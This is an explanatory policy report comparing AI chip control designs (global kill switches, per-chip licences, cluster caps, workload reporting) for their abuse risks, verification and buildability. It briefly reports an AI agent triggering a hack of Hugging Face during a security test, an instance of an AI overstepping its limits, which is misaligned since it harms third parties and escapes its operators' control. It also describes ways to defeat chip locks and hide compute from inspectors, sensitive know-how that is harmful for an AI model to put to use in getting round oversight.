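Inspectors who can check what a chip is computing could misuse what they learn. An authority that can stop chips could also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. There are four main abuses to guard against, and a design that prevents one of them can make another easier:

- coercion, where an authority stops one country's or company's chips, or threatens to, in order to get a concession;
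- exemption, where those in control keep their own side's chips running while everyone else's stop;
- ransom, where someone who can stop every chip makes demands of the whole world;
- spying, where an authority uses the control to learn the secrets of chip owners and their customers.

| Design | Coercion | Exemption | Ransom | Spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global switch | Hard, though a stop hurts some countries much more than others | Possible with chips made without the lock, or with secret signatures | Easy if one refusal is enough | Almost nothing to learn |
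| Per-chip licence | Easy | Easy | Possible, by refusing all renewals | Reveals who owns which chips and how much they may run |
| Cluster cap | Only at the point of sale if fixed; at any time if adjustable | Easy, by selling capped chips abroad and uncapped ones at home | Only if adjustable | Little to learn |
| Workload attestation | Indirect, through penalties based on the reports | Possible, by not demanding reports from one's own side | No | The most serious risk |
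| Usage reporting | Indirect, as with attestation | Possible, as with attestation | No | Reveals totals, and perhaps locations and customers |

### Why the global switch is hard to aim

A global switch uses signatures that aren't tied to particular chips, so its signers can't stop a rival's chips and leave their own running. A government that used the switch to punish another country would also shut down its own AI companies and research centres. In theory, this makes the switch useless for coercing selected countries and gives signers a strong reason not to stop the chips over a minor dispute.

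This reasoning holds only if the signers would lose a lot from a shutdown. The signers in *d/acc* are international bodies, which own hardly any AI chips. A shutdown would instead hurt their member states, some far more than others. Suppose country A has 60% of the world's equipped chips, country B has 2%, and B has enough influence over one signer to make it refuse to sign. A would lose 30 times as much computing as B. B would also make many enemies, because every other country's chips would stop too, but it could still harm A much more than itself.

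A government could also order chips without the lock for its own use. Buterin thinks a hardware control would make military exemptions harder, but the law would still have to specify which chips need the lock, and it could exempt military purchases. The hardware mainly prevents last-minute exemptions, because a government that wanted its military computing to continue through a pause would have to buy unlocked chips in advance.

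A signer with unlocked chips is especially dangerous under a global switch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips. If everyone else's chips still need that state's signature, it could use the switch as a weapon, disabling all its rivals' chips at once by refusing to sign while its own keep running.

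A manufacturer might also secretly build in a flaw that could be used to stop particular chips, because device independence describes only the official signature.

States that can make their own chips could also leave the scheme openly by producing unlocked ones. Petrie and colleagues expect this to happen gradually, which would give other countries time to react. Aarne and Petrie note that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that governments could keep it that way.

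### How many signers it takes to run or stop the chips

Under Buterin's scheme, any one of the three signers can stop every equipped chip by refusing to sign, then demand something in return for restarting them. Requiring fewer signatures would prevent a single signer from doing this. If the chips need *k* signatures from *n* signers, stopping them takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, because that leaves only *k* − 1 signatures.

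Aarne and Petrie write that *n* − *k* votes are needed to block a decision that requires *k* of *n* signatures, which is one too few. If the chips need five signatures out of seven, two refusals still leave five, so blocking takes three.

For a fixed number of signers, *n*, the number of signatures needed to run the chips and the number of refusals needed to stop them add up to *n* + 1. Making ransom harder therefore also makes a justified pause easier to veto.

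To see how much this matters, suppose each signer has a 5% chance in any year of trying to hold the world to ransom. In a real emergency, each has a 60% chance of agreeing to a pause. If they all decide independently, the results are:

| Scheme | Signatures to run | Refusals to stop | Yearly chance of enough signers for ransom | Chance of a pause in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 14% | 94% |
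| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 65% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 90% |

Under a 3 of 3 scheme, all three bodies must agree to keep the chips running, so any one of them can trigger a pause and the others can't veto it. Under 2 of 3, any two bodies can keep the chips running over the third's objection, so ransom is rare but a needed pause fails about a third of the time. Ransom and failed pauses are both less common under 5 of 7 than under 2 of 3 because the scheme draws on more independent judgements.

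That advantage disappears if the signers aren't independent. If three of the seven belong to one alliance, the alliance can stop every chip by itself, just as a single signer can under 3 of 3. Choosing signers with different interests may therefore matter more than choosing *k*.

The number of signatures required also determines how many signers must conspire to grant a secret exemption. During a pause, any *k* signers could give a favoured owner a valid set of signatures, unless the chips accept only published signatures. This would take three signers under 3 of 3, two under 2 of 3 and five under 5 of 7. A lost key has the same effect as a refusal to sign, which is another reason to avoid a scheme that needs every signature.

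Some people might welcome the power to hold everyone to ransom. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that this power could help a group of states obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. They also consider letting any major party veto AI development, since the technology could threaten everyone's survival. But a signer would take the same action, refusing to sign, whether the aim was to stop a dangerous AI or to extract money. Only people can judge whether the refusal is justified, and they may disagree.

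### Per-chip licences as a sanctions tool

A per-chip licence makes coercion easy because an authority can single out one company. The authority may not even have to refuse a renewal, since an owner whose licences last only a week has to stay on good terms with it all year.

Buterin has this kind of selective power in mind when he criticizes export controls in *d/acc* for inherently having a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. If the US government held the only licensing keys, it could apply that philosophy to chips it had already allowed companies to sell.

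China has reacted strongly to suspicion of such a control. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The agency cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It gave no public evidence of a switch in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

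Nvidia objects to kill switches in general. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 post ("No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.") that kill switches would help hackers and hostile actors and damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. But customers who avoided them for that reason would be taking the risk of coercion seriously. Reber's objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to a licence system that buyers know about and experts can examine, but his point about the owner's lack of control does, because a licence has to restrict the chip even when the owner objects.

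The power to single out chips also has legitimate uses. Suppose a government might have reported a batch of chips lost in transit and then secretly used them. Other governments could ask the authority to deny those chips a licence, which would restore some confidence whether or not the report was true. A global switch can't stop those chips without stopping everyone else's.

The other governments would still need proof that the authority hadn't secretly licensed the missing chips. The authority can easily prove that a licence exists by showing the signature. But according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proving that nobody signed one would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the private key.

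Several governments could share the licensing power, and the risk of abuse would then depend on how many must sign each owner's licence. If any one of five governments can grant a licence, all five have to refuse before an owner loses permission. This protects owners against coercion, but it also lets each government keep its friends' chips running. If all five have to sign, a single government can cut off any owner it dislikes. Requiring three of the five prevents one government from doing either alone, but a coalition of three could still punish or protect an owner.

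### Location locks and cluster caps

A location check becomes an enforcement tool if the chip stops working when it can't show that it is near an approved server. Whoever runs the servers then decides where chips may work. If each chip identifies itself, the operator can also shut down a particular chip by not answering its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest making these requests anonymous and having chips accept servers run by different states. Anonymity helps only if the operator has to answer requests from chips it can't identify.

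A fixed cluster cap gives nobody this continuing power, because no authority can tighten the cap to punish a chip's owner once the chip has left the factory. But a government can still decide who gets capped chips. The US proposal to exempt capped chips from export controls would have let foreign buyers have small sets of chips while American companies went on building large clusters. A government that does this exempts its own side, though more openly than if it secretly bought unlocked chips.

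An adjustable cap on cluster size has most of the risks of a per-chip licence. An authority could cut a rival's clusters to 16 chips and leave its own at 100,000. The rival could no longer train large models efficiently, but its chips would still run, so the harm would be smaller than with a complete shutdown.

### What reports can expose

Reports on chip use can reveal valuable secrets even when they omit the model and its data. If a company's chips switch from thousands of small jobs to one enormous job, a competitor could infer that the company has started training its next model. The total computation would show roughly how ambitious the project was. A cloud provider's reports might also identify its customers, including foreign governments.

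Petrie and colleagues would reduce this risk by having chips prove only that a total is below a limit. A chip could also measure its own location and confirm only that it is in an allowed area. Developers have already built prototypes of private model tests, which hide the model from the examiner and the test questions from the developer.

Aarne and Petrie argue that attestation allows deliberate verification but not arbitrary surveillance, because chip owners would know which claims they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This safeguard is weaker if an authority can withhold licences from owners who refuse to answer, as CNAS has proposed. An owner may then have to choose between revealing a secret and losing the chips.

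Without such a link, reporting gives governments no direct way to stop anyone's chips, but it can help them use their existing powers more precisely. For example, a government that already controls exports could use customer reports to decide which companies to blacklist.

Reporting has another advantage when one side cheats. If a state breaks an agreement based on reports, the others can stop complying immediately. If the agreement relies on locks, the cheater may have spent years learning to unlock its chips, while the others remain restricted. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, provided it also addressed the risks that motivated it.

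### Identical rules that governments change jointly

Governments that want enforcement could give every chip the same rules and allow changes only by joint agreement, as Petrie and colleagues propose for the guarantee processor. With identical rules, the governments in charge couldn't easily punish one company.

Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement:

1. Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, has to sign a change to the rules.
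2. Each version of the rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and the chip locks if nobody renews it.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them can extend the current one.

The extension makes ransom much harder, because one approver can block a new rule but can't stop the chips. It also shifts power from the most cautious signer, who can force a pause under a 3 of 3 switch, to the approver most willing to take risks, who can block a new restriction when every approver has to agree to it.

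Extensions also create a way to cheat. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules after a warning sign, but one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. Chips there could not detect that a stricter version existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder but ransom easier again. With three approvers and a majority requirement, two could refuse to extend the rules until the third met their demands.

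Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest to which version they are running, although a state could again claim that some of its chips were lost. They also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. The details are still an open research question.

A rule can be unfair even if it is identical for every country. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, which would suffer most of the harm. Powerful states would therefore probably insist on a veto, while smaller states might get only a collective one.

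A majority of signers might also change who gets a vote. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which an update can replace the list of signers or the procedure for approving later updates. If such a change needed only five of seven signatures, five governments could remove the other two. A safer design would require unanimous consent to change the list, even if ordinary updates needed fewer signatures.

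A scheme could limit future abuse by allowing its rules only to become looser. Owners could then buy chips without fearing new restrictions. But governments couldn't tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger or force owners to fix a flaw in the original rules. This approach might suit a scheme that began with very strict limits after a serious accident and relaxed them as people learned what was safe.

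### Open designs and a guaranteed minimum

Joint control of the official keys doesn't protect against a hidden backdoor, so Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open to inspection. Even open designs can contain subtle weaknesses, and Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest having experts from rival countries design the system together and justify each choice.

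If the countries don't trust one another enough for that, each side could supply its own guarantee processor. Every instruction would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would stop either side from secretly loosening the rules, but a faulty or rigged processor could still lock the device. The design therefore protects better against exemption than against coercion.

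Another safeguard is a guaranteed minimum of permitted use, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired would still work in a small enough cluster with slow outside connections. It could also run jobs that authorities had permanently approved, such as a common scientific simulation or a particular AI model with its safeguards in place. Refusing to sign would then cause much less damage, and people would have less reason to pay a ransom.

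The guaranteed minimum has to be hard to revoke, or the authorities could remove it before making their demands. This also makes mistakes hard to correct, because a model that seems safe may turn out to be dangerous after someone finds a new use for it. Aarne and Petrie expect a guaranteed minimum to be very difficult to build into early versions. If one government could approve jobs by itself, it could also exempt its own projects.

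### A shared limit instead of a shared stop

A control can be fine-grained without letting anyone target particular users. Buterin's weekly message, which lets every chip run, could also set a speed limit, a compute budget or a maximum cluster size, with the same limit applying to every chip. The signers could then change how strict the limit is, but only for everyone at once.

Suppose seven bodies can sign two kinds of weekly message. A full-speed message needs five signatures, and a message allowing 20% of full speed needs only two. If three bodies refuse to sign the full-speed message but at least two sign the slower one, every chip drops to 20%. Stopping the chips completely would require six bodies to refuse to sign either message.

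At 20% speed, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 21 weeks instead of four. Three bodies could slow AI development without stopping every service that depends on AI. They could still demand a ransom, but they could threaten only an 80% cut in speed rather than a complete shutdown. Five bodies would have to conspire to give a favoured owner full speed during the slowdown.

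An 80% cut might not be enough in an emergency. Buterin wants 90–99%, and six bodies might not agree to a deeper cut. The designers could choose a lower speed, but that would make the three bodies' threat more serious.

A shared limit can also affect countries unequally. Lowering the maximum cluster size to 16 chips would hurt a country that trains large models much more than one that mainly runs small ones. Signers could choose a limit to hurt a particular rival, as a majority could when setting rules that apply identically to every country.

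### The 2026 debate over who may order a shutdown

A targeted order can become a general shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its new AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

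The government argued that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help people build a cyber weapon. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and said that other public models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same minor software flaws. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Anthropic was right, the order singled out one company for a risk that its competitors also posed.

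The legal grounds were also unclear. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but barred foreign nationals in general. The department didn't explain which military uses concerned it. Rozenshtein thinks export-control law was a plausible basis for the order, but wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

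The episode partly supports the idea that people hesitate to use a switch that also hurts their own side. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the shutdown harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks.

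But after the general stop, access didn't return equally. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available, while only US-based organizations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. If chips were controlled by a device-independent signature, the government couldn't restore access to them this selectively.

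In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had triggered a hack of the company Hugging Face during a security test. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents.

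Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), one official could order a stop. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The draft also defines the qualifying incidents broadly. They include an AI system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt.

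This power would have some limits. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, and Congress would receive a report on each order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. But it would have to obey the order while the secretary reconsidered, and the request would fail automatically if the secretary didn't respond within five days.

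The draft also shows how easily a law can leave out the military without mentioning it. It covers a system only if the computing to develop it cost more than $100 million, and the operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An army running its own model would fall outside this definition, although the secretary could change it by rule.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems already offered to others. The bill was still in committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new session begins in January, when he will become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

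Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Putting the switch in chips would make these questions more urgent. The July bill relies on companies to carry out orders, so a company that thought an order was illegal could refuse and fight it in court, though it would risk fines of up to $20 million a day. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls CNAS's per-chip licence the "proposed ultimate kill switch". If the government held the keys to those licences, it could stop a company's chips by letting the licences lapse, before a court had heard the case.

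## What inspectors would have to check

A government that lets other countries help decide whether its chips run will want proof that its rivals' chips would stop too. Under a global switch, inspectors would have to establish three facts:

1. New AI chips leave the factory with the lock inside.
2. The lock still works after years in the owner's building.
3. Few AI chips exist outside the scheme.

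Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of hardware-based AI agreements into three sub-problems, which closely match these facts. Governments have to keep new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, and find chips that are already hidden.

Finer designs need the same three facts, although a design that only reports has a meter and a signing key to protect instead of a lock. They also need others:

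| Design | Further facts to check | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Global switch | Whether the signers have secretly signed for anyone, unless chips accept only published signatures | Signing records |
| Per-chip licence | Who holds each chip, and whether the authority has issued secret licences | Chip register and signing records |
| Cluster cap | Which chips can exchange data, and how fast | Cables and network equipment |
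| Workload attestation | What each chip ran, and whether it ran anything else | Signed reports, reruns and outside sensors |
| Usage reporting | How much each chip computed, and perhaps where | Signed totals, bills and location checks |

The global switch has the shortest list, but the facts on it aren't all cheap to check.

### Checking a lock before and during a pause

In peacetime, valid signatures arrive every week, so a chip with a broken lock behaves just like one with a working lock. Inspectors would have to isolate a chip, withhold the next signature and see whether the chip stops on time, which could take a week. This test would expose a lock that the owner had already disabled, but not one that the owner could disable later with a secret command. To look for a way to do that, inspectors would have to open the chip and compare its circuits with the approved design, which would destroy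 the chip.

A worldwide drill wouldn't solve the problem. The signers could let permission lapse for an hour while inspectors watched the power meters, but an owner with altered chips could switch them off for that hour.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident rather than impossible, and compares this with the standard used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. With a good seal, an inspector might need minutes per chip instead of a week. But a seal shows only past tampering, so an owner who planned to break the locks on the first day of a pause would pass every inspection before then.

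The inspectors' job is much easier during a pause because all work is forbidden. They don't have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, which is hard to do with power meters. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) when busy. If the operator has cut the power, even 100 running chips would add about 0.1 MW to the meter reading. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort for any monitored site where other checks leave doubt.

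This check doesn't need a lock in the chip. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres restart. The global switch is easy to verify during a pause mainly because everything stops, and a legal shutdown without special chips would have the same advantage.

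One advantage of the switch over a legal order is that it stops chips even in buildings that no inspector knows about, as long as their locks are intact.

Exceptions would make the check even harder. If chips made before the scheme could keep running, an inspector who found an operating data centre would have to work out whether its chips had ever carried the lock.

### How many chips to test

Buterin writes in *d/acc* that the switch "could be verified with random inspection". Random sampling can work for declared chips, as it can for training records. If 1% of the chips have altered locks, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

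The sample looks less adequate once we convert the percentages into chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 0.1% is 20,200 chips. If those performed like H100s, they could do about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, almost four times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. To have a 95% chance of catching someone who had altered only 1,000 of the 20.2 million chips, inspectors would have to check about 60,000.

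These figures hold only if inspectors recognize every altered lock they test. If they recognized only half, they would need twice as many checks.

Travel is another problem, because a cheater would probably keep the altered chips together. Suppose the world's chips were spread evenly over 1,000 data centres and one owner had altered every chip at a single site. That is 0.1% of the total, so inspectors would need to check 3,000 chips. A random sample of that size would include chips from about 950 sites, so inspectors would still have to visit nearly all of them, even though sampling saves a lot of work at each one.

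A single worldwide sample would also be a poor way to detect altered chips in a small country. If a country owned 5% of the world's chips and altered 1% of them, the altered chips would make up only 0.05% of all chips, and inspectors would need to check about 6,000 chips worldwide. If they sampled that country separately, they would need to check only 300.

Buterin's claim therefore holds for known chips if inspectors can reliably recognize a broken lock and enter almost every data centre. The calculation also requires a sample drawn from all chips, but in practice inspectors can only sample from a list. A government that hides 100,000 chips will leave them off that list, so no number of checks on the declared chips would find them.

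### Chips that nobody has declared

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It was looking for the largest sites, so a broader search would find more.

The owners of chips are easier to trace than the buildings that house them. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

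A million chips is about 5% of the total. If they all stayed outside the scheme and every other chip stopped, the world's computing power would fall by about 95%, which would meet Buterin's target of a 90% cut but fall short of 99%.

Even after a 99% cut, about 200,000 chips would still be running, which could be a serious danger. If they were as fast as H100s and one owner controlled them all, that owner could repeat GPT-5's training run about every nine days. Inspectors therefore need to know who holds the remaining chips as well as how many there are.

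According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The computation in the last column again assumes that each H100 sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.

| Hidden site | Power | What a satellite could see | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
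| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The 10 MW limit rests on one public analysis by Joshua Clymer. His software recognized every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively conceals it.

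Electricity records have similar limits. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock. A load of 0.1 MW wouldn't stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. An owner who generated electricity on site wouldn't appear in the records.

Whether satellites are good enough depends on how much computation is dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a stated size. Two set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>, and the draft treaty sets it at 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, and three days to reach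 10<sup>24</sup>. The container with 100 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit in less than ten months.

Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so governments would have to lower their limits over time. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the limits fall, detecting hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Inspectors can still monitor each known chip, but a smaller hidden site is harder to find, and more ordinary buildings resemble it. By their count, two of the eight proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime*, have no measure for finding hidden chips.

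Working locks and built-in cluster caps would both make hidden sites less dangerous, whether the locks need a shared signature or a licence for each chip. A design that relies on reports would not, because a hidden chip can just not send them. Even with locks, the owner of a secret site could spend years trying to break them without a visit from an inspector.

### Registers that follow chips from the factory

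Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. The chips come from a small number of factories. Finding large data centres might not be enough, because distributed training can make many small sites work as one.

A chip register would list each chip's identity number, owner and location. Inspectors would first count the chips at every declared site. Cameras or location checks would then help detect the removal of any chip. The counting and cameras require no new technology, but governments would have to let inspectors in.

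Inspectors could check the register in both directions. They could pick an entry and ask to see that chip, which would expose chips that had left the site. They could also pick a chip in the data centre and look it up, which would expose chips that the owner hadn't declared. The total number of chips made should also equal the number at registered sites, in transit, or verifiably destroyed. If 50,000 were missing, inspectors would know there was a problem even if they didn't know where to look.

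This accounting is practical for new chips because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. If every new chip entered the register, governments would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement. That hidden stock couldn't grow, and the chips in it would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones.

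Koopmanschap and Barten find a location register in seven of the eight proposals, and Ansari lists chip registries among the measures in the eighth. A global switch would avoid the work of processing licences, but it would still need a register. Inspectors can't draw a random sample without a list of chips, even though the switch's signers can do their job without knowing where any chip is.

### What inspectors would learn

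Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the central political problem a tradeoff between transparency and security. A state has to reveal information to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but it may believe that doing so makes it less safe.

To check a global switch, inspectors would need to know where the data centres are, how many chips they hold and when chips are moved. They wouldn't need to see models, data or customer records. A company might tolerate these checks, since satellite images already show its largest sites, but a military may consider even the location of its computers secret. A rival could also use the inspectors' register of sites to choose targets for sabotage.

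Per-chip licences require similar access. To check a cluster cap, inspectors would also have to trace the cables, which could reveal how a company organizes its training.

Checking workloads is the most intrusive because inspectors need evidence about the work itself. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would combine special-purpose verification devices in data centres with a neutral data centre that both sides had checked. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

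Until such tools exist, governments can rely on giving inspectors access instead, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide, which is plausible at a site the inspectors know about. But inspectors who can question researchers can also learn their best ideas, and may come from a country where the company has competitors.

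The global switch is therefore less intrusive than workload checks and about as intrusive as per-chip licences. Its advantage over workload checks matters if governments mainly worry about exposing their models and data, but it is small if they mainly want to hide where their chips are.

### What nuclear inspection offers

The IAEA compares countries' declarations of nuclear material with its own measurements, and uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved the material between visits. It makes roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, so there is precedent for inspection on the scale of a few thousand chip checks.

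Chips are easier to account for than uranium powder in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, while measurements of the powder always have some error. But uranium leaves particles that inspectors may find on a cloth swab years later, and a chip removed from a building leaves no comparable trace.

Nuclear inspection has also failed because of undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material, and some of the secret work took place at a site the inspectors visited. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which countries agree to declare more and give inspectors wider access. An AI agreement that began with random checks of declared chips would have the same weakness as the earlier nuclear inspections, because those checks would not cover undeclared chips.

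The nuclear precedent is weakest for the United States and China, which would be the most important countries in an AI chip agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require either of them, or Russia, Britain or France, to accept IAEA inspections. All five have volunteered some civilian sites, but the treaty has never made the United States or China open its military facilities.

A better precedent for rivals of similar strength is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Harack and colleagues credit partly to new ways of verifying missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, so a single one found after the deadline would be a violation, and inspectors didn't have to judge what it was for. A complete pause has the same advantage over a rule that allows some training. Each side also stationed inspectors outside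 one of the other's missile plants to check what left, and governments could do the same at chip packaging plants. However, many of those plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so both sides might object to the terms on which Chinese inspectors could work there.

Researchers from the United States and China are now studying such precedents together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could expand what the two countries can agree on, especially for cross-border risks.

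### Who would do the work

The signers of a global switch have little routine work, though they have to show that they haven't secretly signed extra messages. An authority that issues per-chip licences has much more work to do.

Under either design, chipmakers would have to build the lock, open their factories to inspectors and record every chip they shipped. A fixed cluster cap would put more of the burden on them, because most of the control happens before the chips are sold.

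Under the global switch, data centres would have to let inspectors in and give up a few chips for testing. If each of 3,000 tests took one chip out of use for a week, the loss would be 3,000 chip-weeks, which is negligible for a stock of 20.2 million chips. Workload checks would require much more of data centres, which would have to install devices, store records and set aside computers for reruns. Current rules are far lighter. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

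Under every design, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to search for hidden chips. Inspectors can visit a suspicious building only if someone tells them about it, and a secret site with 1,000 chips may look like a supermarket from above. Its staff know what is inside, so Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes.

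## What it takes to build each design

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, already has several of the parts that a lock or a usage meter would need. It checks its firmware's signature at start-up, blocks a return to older firmware, and can cancel keys, according to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Ansari adds that it counts its floating-point operations and the data it sends over its links. Nvidia's chips also reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors each, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls these a promising place to run a guarantee processor's rules without new hardware.

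A RAND report that Ansari cites found that these features don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. An owner could, for example, use voltage glitching, which means disturbing the power supply at the exact moment when the chip checks a signature. The check may then pass by mistake, and the chip would load firmware that the manufacturer never signed.

How much more protection a design needs depends on who attacks it. Ansari expects that companies trying to avoid costs or reporting will mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which chipmakers largely know how to prevent. Well-funded criminals could also use equipment anyone can buy to glitch a chip's voltage, or to measure its power use and work out its secrets. A state could open the chip and edit its circuits with a beam of charged particles.

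Even a state would struggle to disable Petrie's embedded off-switch on thousands of chips one at a time. Suppose each chip has 10,000 security blocks and an attacker has to disable just over half of them, with one edit per block. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 50 million edits. At one hour per edit, that is 5,700 years of work for one machine, or almost six years for 1,000 machines.

The attacker would do better to look for a flaw that all the blocks share, or to plant one before the factory makes the chips. Ansari considers this kind of sabotage the more serious threat from states, and it could affect any design that relies on hardware in the chip. No single technique reliably prevents it, so *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of defence.

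### Ansari's readiness ratings

In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware controls on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" control has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" control is one that engineers could build without fundamental research. A control that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" control has no clear path to being built.

| Design | Rating of the closest mechanisms |
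|---|---|
| Global switch | Off-switches in the chip: requires R&D. Signatures from several parties to start a training run: speculative |
| Per-chip licence | Licences that the chip enforces, and meters that count its operations: requires R&D |
| Cluster cap | Limits in outside network equipment: near-term. Limits in the chip: speculative |
| Workload attestation | Reports from protected areas of the chip, training records and guarantee processors: requires R&D |
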